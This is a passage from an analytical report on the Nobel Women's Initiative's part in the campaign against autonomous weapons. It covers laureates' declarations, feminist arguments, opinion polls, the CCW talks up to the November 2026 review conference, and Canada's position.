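The list of signatories was less independent of the campaign than it looks. Besides the Initiative's six members, it included Pugwash, which sat on the campaign's steering committee, and the landmine coalition that Jody Williams had once coordinated. Those eight make up two-fifths of the signatories. Tutu and the four former presidents were probably more useful, because they could interest people who didn't follow disarmament. Barack Obama and Shimon Peres, both peace laureates, did not sign. They were then presidents of the United States and Israel, two of the countries moving towards greater autonomy in weapons.

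The statement did not bring about the UN talks, which governments had already agreed to on 15 November 2013, with none opposed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014). Williams presented the statement at the meeting, and the campaign mentioned the 20 laureates to governments again the following November.

Global News' *Nobel Peace Prize laureates add support to ban on 'killer robots'* shows how the statement reached the public. The laureates' fame got the subject into the news. The Canadian outlet led with them, named Tutu and de Klerk, and quoted the warning that such weapons would make wars easier. It then introduced Arkin and Sharkey as opponents in the coming debate, so readers also learned that a roboticist disagreed with the laureates.

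### Later declarations by laureates

Peace laureates repeated the call at their summit in Rome on 12–14 December 2014. Their final declaration, reproduced by Granoff (2015) in *Living Peace*, has two sentences on killer robots, among passages on nuclear weapons, climate change and poverty. It was mostly a restatement by the same people, since six of the nine individual laureates who attended were members of the Initiative, and a photograph shows Williams and Gbowee working on the text. According to a note at the end, the declaration does not necessarily bind any participant, because some of the twelve organisations present, such as the UN's climate panel, cannot endorse specific policies.

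Maria Ressa, who belongs to the Initiative, also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which its organisers launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses of AI to prohibit. They listed killing without meaningful human control as an example of a possible prohibition, but did not endorse any specific prohibition.

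In July 2026 more than 200 laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others met at the Vatican and in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* reports that Williams spoke on a panel about the moral challenges of AI in war, that Ressa spoke at the signing ceremony, and that the laureates in attendance signed the resulting Rome Declaration. Ressa almost certainly signed, and Williams probably did if she stayed for the ceremony, but there is no public list of signatories.

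Signing the Rome Declaration would not have renewed the laureates' support for a ban on killer robots, because the adopted text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), never mentions autonomous weapons. Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* gives the declaration a long title that does mention them. The participants asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and wanted no automated system to make the final decision to launch. They borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on killer robots and applied it only to nuclear weapons. Callamard did condemn autonomous weapons at the assembly, calling the idea of machines deciding to kill "repugnant".

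### The feminist argument

Williams's main contribution to the feminist case concerned who gets to speak. None of the 18 experts who spoke at the UN meeting in May 2014 was a woman. In *Foreign Policy* that June, Williams wrote that organisers had privately told men from the campaign that there were "no suitable women" for the panels. In their defence, officials pointed out that one moderator was a woman. Norway was the only government to protest officially. It cited the UN resolution on women, peace and security, and noted that the campaign's own side events were balanced. Article 36 then started a list of men who refused to speak on all-male panels, and more than three dozen signed within days.

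In the same article, Williams wrote that killer robots "are not a gendered issue", because they would affect women and men alike. Her complaint was about women's exclusion, and it does not require believing that women are more peaceful than men or would have reached different conclusions about the weapons.

Other feminists connect the weapons themselves to ideas of masculinity that treat force and domination as strength. Robitzki's *Meet the People Fighting Back Against Militarized Killer Robots* reports that Williams made a crude version of this point to *The Guardian* in about 2019, attributing the weapons to men's sexual excitement over new hardware. The Mexican campaigner Wanda Muñoz argued more carefully, in the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Meet Wanda Muñoz, Mexico*, that societies with more weapons have more violence against women, and that men hold most of the weapons and the power.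 The Initiative's *2024 Nobel Peace Prize Honors Survivors of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) links nuclear weapons to "notions of power and dominance" and recommends an article by Ray Acheson.

Acheson, who long directed disarmament work at the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, developed the argument much further than Williams or the Initiative. Acheson is partly concerned with how a machine would sort people into targets. American officials reportedly counted men of military age in drone strike zones as fighters unless evidence showed otherwise, and a programmer could build the same assumption into a weapon. In *Gendering a Warbot* (2016), Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, instead examines how humanoid military robots reproduce ideas about male and female bodies.

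Muñoz also raised the problem of sorting, but she stressed errors. She cited research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which facial recognition failed for about 1 percent of white men and 35 percent of black women. The software guessed a person's sex from a photograph and did not identify individuals, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a weapon would pick the wrong target. Better training data can reduce such errors. Acheson's objection is harder to address with better technology, because a weapon that recognised every man correctly could still treat being a man as evidence of being a fighter.

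Critics object that this approach stereotypes men as violent and women as peaceful, when women also serve in armies and design weapons. They add that it distracts from the legal questions on which governments have to agree. The charge of stereotyping is a fair criticism of Williams's remark in *The Guardian*. Acheson can answer that the target is a set of ideas that institutions reward and that women can hold too. A central legal rule requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, so a weapon that used sex as a shortcut would raise a legal problem as well as a feminist one. The link between masculinity and weapons is less useful in a negotiation, since it applies to tanks as much as to killer robots and does not help anyone draft a prohibition.

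### What surveys show

O'Sullivan told the Initiative that she had "never met a single person" who thought giving guns to robots was a good idea. Surveys have found many people who do, though opponents usually outnumber them. The results matter legally as well as politically because the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate those dictates.

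In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Fifty-five percent opposed fully autonomous weapons, most of them strongly, and 26 percent were in favour. The others were unsure.

The campaign commissioned larger polls from Ipsos, which questioned about 19,000 people online in 26 countries in December 2018 and a similar number in 28 countries two years later. Ipsos explained how the weapons differed from drones and asked how people felt about their use in war. Both times, just over three in five opposed it and about one in five supported it. In India, supporters outnumbered opponents. Two-thirds of the opponents in 2018 objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 percent cited the lack of accountability, so Williams's moral argument was also the more popular one. Both polls predate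 Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed opinions, especially in Europe.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that such questions measured people's reactions to the weapons in isolation. For *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he gave different groups of Americans different scenarios. People were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Majority opposition to the weapons may therefore not hold in a war. The effect of protecting troops also gives some support to Williams's prediction that wars would be easier to start.

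## Pressure on governments in Geneva and Ottawa

In the talks on autonomous weapons, the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) make decisions by consensus. The Nobel Women's Initiative and the other members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have no vote, but campaigners attend as observers and try to persuade the diplomats.

### Lobbying without a vote

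Observers can normally speak in open sessions, usually after governments. Campaigners also hold side events in the breaks, brief journalists and meet delegations in private. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* lists two side events on one day of that month's expert session.

Campaigners do much of their work in writing before a meeting starts. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots published *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, which asked governments to defend the draft text at the next expert session, call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October, and agree in November to negotiate a protocol within a year.

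The campaign also had a plan in case of a veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who must call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. Sixty-six had already said they were ready to negotiate. But a government ready to negotiate alongside Russia and the United States may not be willing to call a conference over their objections. Even if a majority convened the conference, any one delegate could still block the protocol if the delegates kept to consensus.

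In a CCW (2025) working paper, 42 governments wrote that the draft text had benefited from the "engagement and expert insights" of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations. Diplomats tend to be polite in such papers, so this praise is weak evidence that campaigners changed any particular rule.

Campaigners' access depends on the states. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

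In November 2026 Russia tried to restrict observers, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. It wanted them to speak only in one slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted the slot stopped if any state complained. Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, but the limits would also have applied to campaigners. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected. Because of the dispute, two smaller CCW meetings that month ended without adopting an agenda.

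### Williams's appearances

Jody Williams did much of her lobbying outside the expert sessions. She briefed Italian politicians in 2013. At the first expert meeting, in May 2014, she presented the laureates' joint statement, and afterwards she criticised the all-male panels in print.

At the campaign's meeting in Berlin in March 2019, Williams told reporters that fully autonomous weapons could be in use within three or four years, and urged Germany to lead the effort to ban them. Germany was a sensible choice because its governing parties had promised in 2018 to seek a worldwide ban, and its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, was calling for human control over lethal weapons. But Maas was working with France on a non-binding declaration, since the major military powers opposed a treaty. Germany said in 2025 that it was ready to negotiate, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed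 its defence policy.

In October 2019, Williams held a press conference at UN headquarters in New York while the General Assembly's disarmament committee was in session. Campaign coordinator Mary Wareham and former AI worker Liz O'Sullivan appeared with her.

The Berlin and New York appearances were campaign events, so they count as the Initiative's work only in the sense that one of its leaders spoke.

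### From an informal meeting to a draft text

In November 2013 governments agreed only to hold four days of informal discussion the following May, under a French chair, on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". By the end of that meeting, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See had called for a ban. Two more informal meetings followed. In December 2016 the CCW's fifth review conference, a larger meeting that the parties hold about every five years, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

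The group had planned to meet in August 2017, but governments had not paid their CCW dues, so the first session took place in November. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The next review conference, in December 2021, extended the discussions without starting negotiations. In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to an official CCW (2025) report. The parties left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

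Supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it passed a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. That resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which countries outside the CCW could attend.

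In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution with 156 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In the final text, the Assembly called on CCW parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

The votes show that most governments are worried about the weapons, but fewer governments support a treaty than voted for the resolutions. None of the three resolutions started negotiations, and a government could vote for them without wanting binding rules. The United States voted for the first and against the third, and did not support a treaty either time.

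In September 2025, 42 states made a more specific statement, which they repeated in a working paper that November. They considered the experts' draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin. The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. Its main standard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which seems looser than the meaningful human control that campaigners want.

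These states were therefore not offering to negotiate the outright ban that Williams had called for in 2011. The campaign accepted the draft as a starting point but complained that it did not address weapons designed to target people, which the campaign wants to ban.

Seventeen of the 42 states belong to NATO, including France and Germany. Finland signed even though it was leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, while Poland and the three Baltic states, which were also leaving, did not. Finland's example suggests a government can want landmines back because of Russia and still favour rules on autonomous weapons. Finland may also have found it easy to sign, because joining negotiations does not oblige a country to accept the result.

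During the expert session of March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70. WILPF (2026), the women's peace league behind Reaching Critical Will, notes that a group of African states had joined the call. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but the session's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that governments would realistically miss that deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026). He also warned that if the CCW could not agree in November, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty.

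The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting (United Nations transcript, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) presented this as an agreement among all 128 parties. Løvold called the report heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia. Both accounts may be right, because every party had to accept the text.

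### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, according to ABC News. Under the main proposal, governments would negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations, Reuters reported on the opening day (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

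Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session, again over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Even so, governments were making statements about the weapons by Tuesday, and Pakistan said the decision would make or break the convention's credibility.

Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign had counted 130 in August, but that figure included every country that had expressed support up to then. The lower number probably reflects which countries spoke up in Geneva, and does not mean that 32 countries had changed their minds.

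The proposal became weaker from Thursday onwards. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that advocates stronger international law, reported the successive versions.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
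| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2:00 version kept the word "negotiate", which was later removed, but no longer said that the instrument would be binding. This was the biggest concession by supporters of a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates said that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

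It is less clear which words the United States refused, because the final bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold says the United States helped Russia weaken the text throughout the week. A Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

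Governments now have until 2028 to work out the instrument. The rules they suggest could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer Robots*. The CCW's parties would have to decide by consensus again to turn them into a binding protocol, so Russia and the United States would each have another veto.

The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024. But unlike the CCW group, that committee had a convention as its stated goal and could vote if it failed to reach consensus. The CCW group's new mandate goes only slightly further than the one from 2023, since the group is now supposed to produce a whole instrument instead of a set of elements for one.

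The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward", though Switzerland had reason to present the conference as a success because a Swiss ambassador had chaired it. The campaign called the mandate "watered-down", and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC 2026). Before the conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, had already urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW.

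### Canada

Canada was an obvious country to lead such a process because of its part in the landmine treaty. It made its first statement on autonomous weapons in 2013. In its 2017 defence policy, the government promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force but did not specify how much involvement that meant.

In November 2017 more than 200 Canadian AI researchers wrote to the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, asking Canada to support a ban at that month's CCW talks. The organisers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, three of the best-known scientists in the field, and Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Trudeau's government was promoting Canadian AI research at the time, so it could hardly dismiss the researchers' expertise.

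Two years later, in December 2019, Trudeau adopted the goal. In the public mandate letter that Canadian prime ministers give each minister to set priorities, he instructed his foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to advance international efforts to "ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons systems".

The researchers can take some credit for the instruction because they put the idea to Trudeau directly, as can Mines Action Canada, which had pressed the government on the issue for years. It is unclear what the Nobel Women's Initiative itself asked of the Canadian government. It had its office in Ottawa and, as a member of the campaign's steering committee, shared responsibility for the campaign's demands on all governments, including Canada's, but that is not enough to credit it with the instruction.

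The instruction had little effect. Canada was not among the states that supported a ban in 2020, and Trudeau did not repeat the goal in his December 2021 letter to a later foreign minister, Mélanie Joly. In 2023 Canada joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles to the CCW experts. The articles mostly restated existing limits in the laws of war.

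The wording of the 2019 letter may have made it easy for governments to do so little. If a "fully autonomous" weapon is one with no human involvement, few armies want such weapons, and a government could support a ban on them while opposing rules on the weapons it might buy.

Canada voted for the General Assembly resolutions of 2023 and 2024, which committed it to very little. It was not one of the 42 states that declared in a 2025 paper that they were ready to negotiate, or one of the seven that proposed negotiations before the 2026 conference. This does not prove that it opposed a treaty, since about thirty more states joined the call in March 2026 and 98 supported binding rules that November. Canada's close military ties with the United States may have made it cautious. But 17 other NATO members signed the 2025 paper, so NATO membership did not prevent Canada from signing.
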